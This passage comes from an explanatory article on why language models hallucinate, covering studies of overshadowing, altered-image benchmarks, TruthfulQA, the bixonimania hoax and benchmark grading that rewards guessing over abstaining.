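There is less evidence from models in ordinary use. The training text of the open model OLMo is public, so the researchers could count how often it mentions different groups of people. Asked for outstanding female AI scientists, OLMo included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are both men. A Qwen chatbot named Bengio, a Canadian, when asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning. GPT-4o correctly gave a dead cat put in Schrödinger's box no chance of being alive, but it gave the cat a 50% chance in a longer version that described more of the famous thought experiment. These examples were chosen to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often overshadowing occurs. Overshadowing also doesn't easily explain a possible conflation such as "basilar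 ganglia", in which the rarer phrase appeared instead of the common one.

### Giving the neglected word more weight

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called CoDA, which changes how a model picks its next token and needs no further training. CoDA hides one word of the question at a time and compares the model's probabilities with and without that word. If hiding a word barely changes the likely answers, the word probably had too little influence, so CoDA favours answers that become more likely when the word is present.

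In the thumb example, a model given the full question might assign "median" a probability of 0.6 and "ulnar" 0.3. With the muscle's name hidden, it might assign them 0.8 and 0.1. CoDA in effect divides each word's first probability by its second, which gives 0.75 for "median" and 3 for "ulnar", so it chooses "ulnar". A very unlikely word could also have a high ratio, so CoDA considers only tokens with at least a hundredth of the probability of the most likely one.

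With a small Llama 2 model, CoDA raised accuracy from 41.4% to 65.0% on the researchers' own questions about the dates of events. When the model was asked to finish a proverb with an unusual word, such as ending "Actions speak louder than" with "thoughts", accuracy rose from 28.8% to 41.9%. When it had to answer from a passage in which the researchers had swapped the correct name for another, accuracy rose from 8.5% to 26.8%.

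The gains are substantial, but the model still failed most of the time on the proverbs and the altered passages. Those two tests also reward a model for following the text it is given even when that text contradicts what it correctly remembers about the world, which is different from recalling a rare fact. Scores on five general tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by about two points or less, so the method did little damage elsewhere.

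### The seahorse emoji

Overshadowing may also help explain one of the best-known false claims by recent chatbots, that there is a seahorse emoji. There has never been one, and a formal proposal to add one failed in 2018. Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* dates the first reports of the error to October 2024 and lists ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini among the chatbots affected. The chatbots often first say that the emoji exists, then contradict themselves at length. In an exchange quoted in Futurism's *In Its Confusion*, GPT-5 gave one wrong emoji after another, including one it labeled the "FINAL ACTUAL TRUE ANSWER".

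The false claim and the long struggle that follows it need separate explanations. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* gives Brian Huang's explanation of the struggle. To write a token, a model must build a pattern of numbers resembling the one that stands for that token. For the seahorse, it builds something like "seahorse" plus "emoji", but no token matches, so it outputs the closest real one. The model then tries to correct the wrong emoji in its own text, but fails for the same reason.

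This doesn't explain why the model first answered that a seahorse emoji exists. *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes an analysis by Theia Vogel, an independent researcher, who offers two possible explanations. Many people wrongly remember a seahorse emoji, so models may have learned the claim from them. Or both models and people may have inferred that one exists because many other sea animals have emojis.

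The second possibility resembles overshadowing, although nobody appears to have tested whether it is. Questions of the form "Is there a ... emoji?" share most of their wording, and the answer is yes for fish, dolphins and octopuses. For a model to answer no, the single word "seahorse" would have to outweigh that pattern. Strict overshadowing would also require the training text to state that no seahorse emoji exists, and outsiders cannot check whether it did.

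Researchers could help separate the two explanations by asking models about other sea animals that have no emoji and that people do not falsely remember having one. If models claimed that those emojis exist too, generalisation would be the better explanation. If they were wrong only about the seahorse, they probably learned the claim from people.

According to heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, Gemini and Meta AI recognised the emoji as an example of the *Mandela effect*, a false memory that many people share. Gemini also mentioned the discussions on TikTok and Reddit. The correct answer therefore seems to have become easier to give once people had written about the mistake, although it is unclear from the report whether Gemini learned of those discussions in training or by searching.

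### Five-legged dogs and four-striped shoes

In a test with pictures, the right answer is in front of the model. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things and asked five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, to count features in them. The pictures included 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. Others showed an Adidas shoe with a fourth stripe, national flags with an extra star and chessboards with a missing piece. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

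All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17.05% across seven kinds of picture and was 2.12% on animals. About 75.70% of the time, the models gave the answer that would be right for a normal version of the subject. The researchers also asked yes-or-no questions about the altered pictures, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" for an animal with an extra leg. Accuracy was 25.11%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

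The perfect score on unaltered pictures shows that the models recognised the subjects, but not that they could count, because a model could get it without counting, by recalling that dogs have four legs. Miscounting would also explain some of the usual answers, since anyone who overlooks one leg of a five-legged dog will say four. The yes-or-no results and those from two other checks are harder to explain by miscounting.

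In the first, the researchers removed the background from the pictures. Accuracy rose to 38.14% and the share of usual answers fell to 35.12%, although the parts to be counted had not changed. In the second, they trained a simple classifier to count legs from the output of a model's image-processing component. The classifier was right 95.26% of the time, so that output still contained the information about the extra leg. They must have used open models, because outsiders can't examine the internals of the five commercial ones.

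Familiarity is only part of the explanation. Some of the pictures were grids of dots or marks that the researchers had invented, with one cell that broke the pattern. The models could not have learned the right number for that cell beforehand, yet their accuracy was only 22.44%. More than half of the wrong answers matched what the neighbouring cells suggested. The models followed the dominant pattern, whether it came from training or from the rest of the picture.

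Applying overshadowing to these results is conjecture, since Zhang and colleagues studied only text, but the resemblance is close. The recognisable dog corresponds to the shared wording, "four" to the common continuation, and the extra leg to the small distinguishing detail. Vo and colleagues also found signs that larger models in two open families did worse, as Zhang and colleagues' law would predict. Telling the models to double-check their answers or rely only on the picture helped very little. Longer reasoning helped at first, but accuracy on some of the questions peaked at about 40% and then declined.

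GPT-5 and Grok 4, which came out later in 2025, made similar errors. People working under a time limit did far better than the models, but their scores ranged from about 45% to 96%, so the altered details were not always easy to see.

### Famous photographs with the wrong person in them

The newest large test of this kind shows that the problem persisted in models released in 2026. *Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 models on 1,507 edits of famous photographs, film stills and paintings, mixed with 474 untouched originals. Most of the edits contradicted a single known fact, for example by adding a jet airliner to a print from 1900. They were so clean that two programs for detecting fakes did little better than chance.

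In one test, models were asked who was in each of 132 pictures where an artificial face had replaced a public figure's. They named the original public figure in up to 72.7% of their replies. This could be a reasonable inference, because a viewer can often tell from the setting who ought to be there, and the question didn't hint that the picture had been altered.

The researchers also showed the face by itself and asked whether it belonged to the named person. Among the pictures for which the open model Kimi K3 correctly said no, it still judged 63.6% authentic when it saw the full photograph, with the rest of the scene visible.

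Cropping had an effect similar to removing the background in the earlier study. When the edit was away from the main figure, telling the models the true event and date did not help them identify what was wrong in the full photograph. When the researchers cropped away the familiar composition, all 21 models in this part of the test based more of their verdicts on the altered person or the fact the alteration contradicted. Cropping can also make a model more likely to call any picture fake, so the researchers cropped authentic pictures in the same way and graded the reason for each verdict.

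When told to check the pictures against background knowledge, the leading models labeled more than half of the edited ones fake but often failed to identify what was wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled 80.5% fake and correctly identified the altered thing or the contradicted fact in 55.1%. GPT-5.6 labeled 61.0% fake and had the second-highest identification rate, 36.0%. Without that instruction, both were much better at identifying objects that could not have been there than people who could not have been. GPT-5.6 identified 54.8% of the impossible objects and 5.8% of the impossible people. Another language model graded the explanations, so small differences between models mean little.

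### Hands with six fingers

Two studies from early 2026 tested models on pictures of altered hands. *CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 300 pairs of pictures. Each pair has one normal version and one that defies common sense. A hundred pairs involve unusual numbers of body parts, such as hands with six fingers, a mouth with three rows of teeth and a chicken with six wings. The models saw one picture at a time and got the same question for both versions.

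In the multiple-choice part, the four options are the number in the altered picture, the usual number and two others. This allows a comparison with chance, which the study of directors and birthplaces lacks. A model that picked randomly among the three wrong options would choose the usual number in a third of its errors. If it did so in 15 of 20 errors, it would clearly be falling back on what is normal. Chen and colleagues report that even strong models frequently fell back on the usual number, and single out counting body parts as a persistent difficulty.

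One weakness of the design is that the options and the yes-or-no questions both mention the usual number. For example, "Does the mouth have 2 rows of teeth and not 3 rows?" puts the normal answer in the model's prompt. Vo and colleagues avoided this by asking open questions about legs, and the models they tested still gave the usual number.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, as it answered "five" for a picture of a six-fingered hand. The researchers traced *features*, patterns of activity that they could link to concepts. Features for "hand" were very active and strongly promoted "five", while features for the digit 6 were hardly more active than those for unrelated numbers. Other features took part in counting, but the stronger signals outweighed them. This is what overshadowing would look like inside a model that processes pictures,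 though the researchers present that explanation only as a suggestion. They studied one model and relied on people to decide what each feature represented.

Chen and colleagues give the example of an X-ray showing a hand with six fingers, which some people are born with. "Five" is the right answer for nearly every hand, so a model that always answered five would score well on ordinary scans but fail for patients whose scans are unusual. Their benchmark uses pictures made with image generators and checked by people. Testing models with a neutral question on real X-rays of hands, some normal and some with extra or missing fingers, would show how far the problem extends to medical use.

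## Which false claims are repeated from human writing?

Some of a model's false answers repeat myths that many people have written, such as that knuckle cracking causes arthritis. Others repeat a claim that hardly anyone has written but that no other text contradicts. For example, in 2024 several chatbots described an eyelid disease called bixonimania, which a Swedish researcher had recently invented.

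Another reason to expect errors about familiar subjects is that models repeat false claims from human writing. People have superstitions, folk remedies and jokes about knuckles, eyes and food, but none about the adductor pollicis, a thumb muscle. A model that imitated human writing faithfully would pick up more falsehoods about knuckles, even if it had learned both subjects equally well. However, people also write more true statements about familiar subjects, including corrections of the myths. The share of false statements matters more than their number, and nobody seems to have measured whether that share is higher for familiar subjects.

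A model can repeat an error every time even if only a small majority of human texts contain it. Suppose that six in ten texts about the effects of cracking one's knuckles mention arthritis. A model that imitated these texts perfectly would give that answer a probability of 0.6. If the program running the model always picks the most likely continuation, every reply will mention arthritis.

### Questions written to catch myths

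In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) called false claims that models learn from human writing "imitative falsehoods" and built a test for them. They distinguished these from errors that come from learning too little, such as GPT-3's answer of 14,812 when asked to multiply 1,241 by 123. The correct answer is 152,643. A model that had learned more from its training text would multiply correctly more often, but it would also repeat common myths more often.

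The test has 817 questions in 38 categories. The researchers expected some people to answer each one falsely. They tried an initial batch several times on the largest version of GPT-3 and removed the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They used that experience to write another 380 without testing them on the model. GPT-3 answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack and that people who crack their knuckles a lot may develop arthritis. It also presented fiction as fact, advising anyone who suspected a real person of being a vampire to invite that person in and stake them.

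An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. GPT-3 scored highest among the models, with 58% of its answers truthful when its instructions encouraged truthfulness. But only 21% were both true and informative, so well over half of its truthful answers were uninformative. The human comparison came from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access. Of those answers, 94% were truthful and 87% were both true and informative.

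Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only, "You smash a mirror," while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Small models scored better partly because they gave more uninformative answers, which are hard to mark as false. But larger models also did worse when the researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to prewritten true and false answers, a test in which models could not benefit from giving vague answers.

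The researchers also tested whether the wording of the questions caused the false answers. They changed one to three words in a question so that it no longer involved a misconception, as one could do with the mirror question by asking about a window instead. Larger models did better than small ones on these versions, and the largest did well. Paraphrasing the original questions while keeping the misconception hardly changed the scores.

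This comparison is some of the best evidence on whether familiarity by itself misleads a model. Windows are about as familiar as mirrors, but there is no common superstition that breaking one brings bad luck. If familiarity alone caused errors, large models should have done badly on the altered questions too. However, the altered questions were deliberately easy, and the test had no matching set about obscure subjects.

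TruthfulQA's scores do not measure how often models repeat myths in ordinary use, because the researchers looked for questions that people and GPT-3 get wrong. They also graded the answers themselves. An outside checker disagreed with them on 7% of a sample of 100 questions, too few to affect the main results.

GPT-3 is long out of date, and models released soon after the test first came out already did better, though still far below the human score. A high score from a current model would be hard to interpret because the questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, and the model may have learned them from its training text.

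Developers can also train a model to reject particular myths. In the *BMJ Open* study of health questions, the five chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer. People have written a great deal of nonsense about both, so a model that only imitated human writing would be expected to answer poorly. Developers have probably worked harder on dangerous myths about vaccines than on myths about sports nutrition, but the study did not test this.

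### An eyelid disease that does not exist

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how text from the web reaches a chatbot's answers, so she invented a condition in which too much blue light from screens turns the eyelids pink. According to NDTV, she called it bixonimania because the name sounded ridiculous and "mania" is a psychiatric term that no doctor would use for an eye condition.

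Her team published two blog posts on Medium and two fake papers on a preprint server. Chris Stokel-Walker reported the results in *Nature* in April 2026, and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* summarises his account. Some of the dates come from another summary, the Greek outlet Dnews' *Ερευνήτρια στη Σουηδία εξαπάτησε την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*.

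| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2024 | The team publishes two posts on Medium |
| 13 April 2024 | Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini describe bixonimania as real |
| 26 April 2024 | The first fake paper appears and gives a prevalence of 1 in 90,000 |
| 27 April 2024 | Perplexity gives a prevalence of 1 in 90,000 |
| 6 May 2024 | The second fake paper appears |
| 27 November 2024 | A peer-reviewed article that cites the hoax appears in the journal *Cureus* |
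| March 2026 | ChatGPT gives *Nature* contradictory answers |
| April 2026 | *Nature* publishes its report, and the server withdraws the second paper |

The papers contained many signs that they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and the listed university does not exist. The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), by Izgubljenovic and the equally fictitious Tippet, Thurberg and Deep, claims 92% accuracy in detecting the disease and calls this impressive "as this entire paper is made up". It thanks a professor at the Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals". Both credit the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery".

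NDTV reports that the papers started with such statements, but the admissions are further down. Neither abstract contains a plain admission that the study is fake, though both contain errors that a specialist would notice. Both give the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red, and the second mentions skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI. A lay reader could miss these errors, and so could a program that retrieved only the abstract.

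### What the chatbots had read

Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light and, according to Dnews, advised seeing an ophthalmologist. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched the condition. Some of these answers were responses to direct questions about bixonimania, and others to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

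The Copilot and Gemini answers of 13 April came before either of the two absurd papers that newspapers have generally blamed for the chatbots' errors. The team submitted the first paper two days after those answers, and the server did not post it until 26 April, so the jokes about Starfleet were not yet available to either chatbot. If the chatbots were repeating anything, it was the blog posts.

Copilot may have made up its answer without copying the hoax. Its best-known sentence contains no detail from the hoax and would fit any invented disease. Models often produce such sentences without a source to copy, as they did for the nonexistent concepts in *PHANTOMBENCH*. Gemini's answer is better evidence of copying because it named blue light, unless the question had already mentioned it.

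Perplexity's answer is the clearest case. It gave a prevalence of 1 in 90,000, a figure that Osmanovic Thunström's team had made up and put in the abstract of the first fake paper, which had appeared a day earlier. The figure looks like a typical made-up statistic because it is precise and impossible to check, but a chatbot inventing a number at random would be very unlikely to choose the same one.

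The timing also shows that Perplexity must have found the figure in a live web search, either in the paper or on a page that quoted it. Perplexity searches the web before it answers, and developers need far longer than a day to collect text, train a model on it and test the model before release. Copilot also answers from live search results. Gemini's answer came only four weeks after the blog posts, so search is the more likely source there too. It is unclear from the published accounts whether ChatGPT was searching, so the source of its answers is harder to determine.

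In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says she planned the experiment around Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that developers use as training text. She also says that chatbots now take in information from the internet in real time. In its first weeks, though, the experiment mainly tested how chatbots handle a page they have just found, rather than what they had learned from training text. A model trained on flawless text could have failed in the same way if it relied on whatever the search returned.

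She told Scientific American that when she described pink eyelids, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses. Her final description closely matched the one in her own posts, and no real disease fitted it as well. A patient who gave a vaguer account would have been less likely to get the false diagnosis.

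Bixonimania is therefore almost the opposite of the knuckle myth. Thousands of people have written about knuckles and arthritis, while the bixonimania hoax began with a few pages. It succeeded because no other text used the word, so every page a search could find described the disease as real. The eyelid is a familiar part of the body, but the disease's name was unknown, and an invented disease of an obscure gland might have worked just as well.

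### From the hoax to a medical journal and back

People repeated the hoax too. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes and cited one of the fake papers. They described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition linked to blue light, according to Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI*. *Cureus* retracted the article in March 2026, after *Nature* contacted the journal. The retraction notice, quoted in Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, mentions "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease".

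NDTV takes the citation as a sign that researchers rely on references generated by AI. That is possible, but a person who searched for dark circles and read only the abstract could have made the same mistake. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the article made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, because they now had a peer-reviewed source. This is plausible, but she doesn't describe comparing chatbots' answers from before and after the article's publication.

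By 2026 the hoax had been online long enough to enter the training text of new models, so web search was no longer the only likely way for models to pick it up. In March, ChatGPT's answer to *Nature* was that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". A few days later, its answer was that the disease was real. The change could be due to randomness in how the model chooses words, or to ChatGPT searching the web on one occasion and not the other.

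OpenAI told *Nature* that its technology had become better at providing safe and accurate medical information. Google told the magazine that Gemini's answer reflected the performance of an earlier model. But if that answer came from a live search, replacing the model would solve only part of the problem, because a new model could find the same pages.

The preprint server withdrew Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep's *Bixonimania* on 10 April 2026, nearly two years after posting it, for "fabricated and non-authentic content". About a month after the *Nature* report, the Hindustan Times columnist Anirban Mahapatra and his son asked ChatGPT about the disease. It did not recognise the word and suggested it was a misspelling, slang or a joke. By then a web search would have found news stories about the hoax, so ChatGPT probably answered without searching. If so, this reply is better evidence about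 the model's training than anything the chatbots said in April 2024.

### Glue on pizza and a rock a day

In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews advised a user to mix glue into pizza sauce so that the cheese would stick. Another overview recommended eating at least one small rock a day. The glue advice came from an old joke on the discussion site Reddit, and the rock advice came from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*.

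The writers meant these claims as jokes, not to fool a machine, and expected readers to recognise them without a label. AI Overviews summarise pages that Google's search engine finds, so the errors show that the system failed to tell a joke from advice, not that the underlying model had learned to recommend glue. A summarisation researcher might not call the answers hallucinations, because the source text supports them, although they are false in the real world.

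Like the question about a foot's eyes, asking how many rocks to eat implies that some number is right. Few people have ever written a serious answer, but *The Onion* had published a number, so a search was likely to find it. A lack of serious answers doesn't explain the glue answer, because cheese does slide off pizza and many cooks have given sensible advice about it.

A model may be more likely to repeat a false claim that resembles medical writing. Omar, who led the earlier study of invented details in patients' cases, told *Nature* that hallucination rates rise when text looks professional and reads as though a doctor wrote it, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article for nurses. A 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* found that leading models can repeat false health information written in realistic medical language, according to a news summary collected by the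 fact-checking site Lenz. The fake papers, with their trial designs and significance tests, fit this pattern. The joke about glue does not, so models can also repeat false claims that lack a professional tone.

### Telling repetition from invention

The most direct way to test whether a false claim was repeated from human writing is to look for it in text older than the answer. A match is stronger evidence when the matching detail is more arbitrary. The figure of 1 in 90,000 points to one paper, whereas the phrase "relatively rare" could have come from anywhere. The Copilot and Gemini answers show that whether the text came before the answer matters as much as the match.

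Failing to find an earlier source proves less, because outsiders cannot search most training text, including the hospital reports behind "basilar ganglia". Repeating the question with web search turned off can show whether the answer depends on a live page. If the false claim persists, the model either learned it in training or invented it. Asking many more times can help distinguish the two, because the details should stay the same if the model learned the claim and vary if it invented them arbitrarily. This test is only a rough guide, since a model can repeat the same wrong guess, as ChatGPT did with the birthplaces of basketball players.

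By these tests, four of nine well-known cases are repetitions, three are inventions and two could be either.

| Case | Likely origin | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cracking knuckles causes arthritis | Repetition | Many people believe it |
| Glue in pizza sauce | Repetition | A joke on Reddit |
| A small rock every day | Repetition | Satire in *The Onion* |
| Bixonimania | Repetition | Perplexity's figure matches the fake paper, though Copilot may have improvised |
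| A foot with two eyes | Invention | Lacker chose a subject that nobody writes about |
| The record for walking across the English Channel | Invention | The named holder is a swimmer, and no earlier source for the feat is known |
| The meaning of the badger saying | Invention | The saying was new |
| "Basilar ganglia" | Unsettled | Google blames a common mis-transcription but has published no count |
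| The seahorse emoji | Unsettled | Many people misremember one, but models may have inferred it from other sea animals |

The proportions mean little because the count depends on which cases one considers well known. But repetition clearly cannot explain all the well-known errors, and no one has shown that it explains either of the two about nonexistent anatomy, the foot's eyes and the "basilar ganglia".

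A claim that a model invented can also later become one that models repeat from human writing. A model trained on articles that quoted ChatGPT's invented Channel record could now name the same swimmer by repeating those articles.

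## Why does training reward a guess over an admission of ignorance?

Two stages of a model's development favour guessing. Pretraining leads a model to complete "was born on" with a date even if its training text never gave the person's birthday. Developers then compare models using tests that usually give no credit for "I don't know".

OpenAI published this explanation in September 2025 as a preprint by Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the argument for *Nature* and adds experiments. It explains the role of pretraining with a mathematical proof about idealised conditions, and the role of testing with an argument about incentives. Other work from 2026 suggests that changing those incentives is harder than one might expect.

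### Judging statements and writing them

The proof links writing valid statements to judging whether a statement is valid. It shows that a pretrained model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will also write false ones.

Kalai and colleagues start with all the plausible statements a model could write and divide them into valid statements and errors. They assume that the training text contains no errors, to show that false answers would arise even from perfect data.

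The judging task works like a quiz. Half of its statements come from the training text, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random. The model takes the quiz indirectly. The researchers look up the probability it gives each statement and compare this with a cutoff, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. A statement above the cutoff counts as judged valid, and any other statement counts as judged false. The theorem then says:

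err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is false, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of quiz statements it misjudges. The ratio |V| / |E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, so it is small when possible errors far outnumber valid statements. The last term, δ, is a limited measure of calibration. It compares the combined share of statements above the cutoff in the model's output with their combined share in the training text.

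The factor of 2 comes from how the quiz is built. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz. The model judges an error valid only if it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so each such mistake adds at least twice as much to the model's rate of false output as to its rate of quiz mistakes.

The model can also misclassify a valid statement by giving it too little probability. A calibrated model puts as much total probability below the cutoff as the training text does. Valid statements can account for only a little of that probability, because there are few of them and each is below the cutoff, so the rest has to go to errors.

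For example, suppose the training text never mentions a person's birthday, and the model gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is slightly below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as false, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the quiz, so err_iiv is 50%. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is zero, and the theorem gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

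A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would not resemble its training text. If the text always gave a date, δ would be 100% and the theorem would set no minimum error rate. Pretraining tends to remove the gap that δ measures, because if the model gave the statements above the cutoff too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions. GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions fits this account, since the pretrained model was well calibrated and the model after further training was less so.

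Kalai and colleagues' theorem only rules out a model that closely matches its training text and also avoids errors about facts it had no way to learn, so they do not claim that every language model must hallucinate. Their OpenAI preprint gives the example of a system that uses a fixed database of answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

### Birthdays that appear once

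The *singleton rate* is the share of facts of one kind that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

The theorem holds even for a model that remembers every birthday it saw only once. Singletons matter because they indicate how many birthdays the text left out.

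Suppose the training text contains a million statements of birthdays, and 200,000 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text no longer contains that birthday. A new statement from the same source is much like the removed one, so there is about a 20% chance that its birthday is also missing from the text. This way of estimating what a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing. The model can only guess the missing birthdays, and it will be wrong 364 times in 365. Its overall error rate is then 20% of 364/365, or 19.9%.

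The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. The other 800,000 statements might all be about ten celebrities, each mentioned 80,000 times. Nearly everyone in the text would then appear only once, but the singleton rate would still be 20%. The predicted error rate applies to questions with the same mix, where four in five are about a celebrity.

The full theorem, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, includes some deductions:

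err ≥ sr − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

In this formula sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training statements, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any of the questions. For birthdays, 2 / |E| is about half a percentage point. The next deduction allows for chance. With a million statements it is about 12 points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 8%. With 100 million statements it is about 1.5 points, and the minimum error rate rises to about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, so the minimum can't be much higher than that.

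The assumptions are strict. Each question must have a single right answer, chosen at random and unrelated to the answers to other questions, and there must be only one way to write that answer. The questions must come up as often as they do in the training text, and that text must be free of errors. Birthdays come close to meeting these assumptions. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the relationship between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration.

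Anatomy fits the assumptions much less well. A few nerves supply many muscles, so a model has few wrong answers to choose from and can make a good guess about a muscle it has never read about. If a question has only one plausible wrong answer, 2 / |E| is 200%, and the theorem guarantees nothing. Its prediction is strongest for details with many possible values and no pattern, such as the date a muscle was first described.

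### Why familiar facts escape the bound

If every fact of a certain kind appears many times, the singleton rate is zero and the theorem sets no minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues give the example of country capitals, which models rarely get wrong. This agrees with the finding that models are more accurate on facts that many documents mention. The theorem still allows any error rate, though, so it does not guarantee that models will be right about familiar facts.

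The singleton argument could apply to rare facts about a familiar subject, such as the weight of the smallest bone in the hand. It cannot explain a claim that a foot has two eyes or that a five-legged dog has four legs. The researchers propose other causes for such errors.

One cause of error is a model badly suited to the task. The OpenAI preprint describes asking DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although there is only one, and other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. The word surely appeared many times in the training text, but the model receives it as the tokens "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" instead of as individual letters, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

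The same problem can be proved for an older kind of model, the trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. To continue "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only the words "out of", so it cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If both sentences are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

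Scientific references are an awkward case for the theory. Researchers list papers on their web pages and CVs and cite them in other papers, so few references should appear only once in the training data, but models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. This explanation is plausible, but it comes after the fact. Nearly any error about a common fact could be blamed on a poor model, and the theory gives no practical way to predict which common facts a model will get wrong.

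Unusual questions are another cause. The preprint's example is "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which may be rare in training text and may make some models answer wrongly. Lacker's question about the foot also fits this description.

The last relevant cause the researchers identify is false training text, which produces errors such as the myth about cracking knuckles. They leave it out of the proof but expect it to push error rates above the theoretical minimum. If Google's account is right, false training text would also explain the "basilar ganglia". If the model instead conflated two terms, the error would belong with the letter-counting mistakes. The singleton rate doesn't explain the error in either case, because the basal ganglia appear far too often in medical text.

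### A point for a right answer, nothing for an abstention

Post-training can teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages it.

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 points on average if it guesses and 0 if it says "I don't know". Even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday scores higher on average than abstaining. Under this rule, abstaining is never the better choice, however unsure the model is.

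A penalty for errors can make abstaining the better choice. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3, and abstaining scores 0. A guess with a 60% chance of being right then scores 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain. A guess breaks even when the chance of being right is 75%. In general, a penalty of t / (1 − t) points makes guessing worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above t.

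| Confidence threshold | Penalty for an error | Average score of a 60% guess | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for 75% as 2, which contradicts its own formula. The *Nature* version has 3.)

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea. The American SAT once did it, and some Indian entrance exams have too. Researchers have also built many tests specifically for hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues object that these have little influence compared with the benchmarks that developers advertise. They reviewed ten influential benchmarks, covering subjects from science to programming, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

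The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users' requests on a scale from 1 to 10. It instructs them to give 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

### Similar accuracy, very different error rates

OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own small models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, so it would rank first by accuracy even though it gave nearly three times as many false answers.

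For the *Nature* version, the researchers repeated the comparison and added a condition in which they told the model, as part of the question, that only right answers would count and that it should make its best guess.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| Rerun | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
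| Rerun | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Rerun, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| Rerun, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

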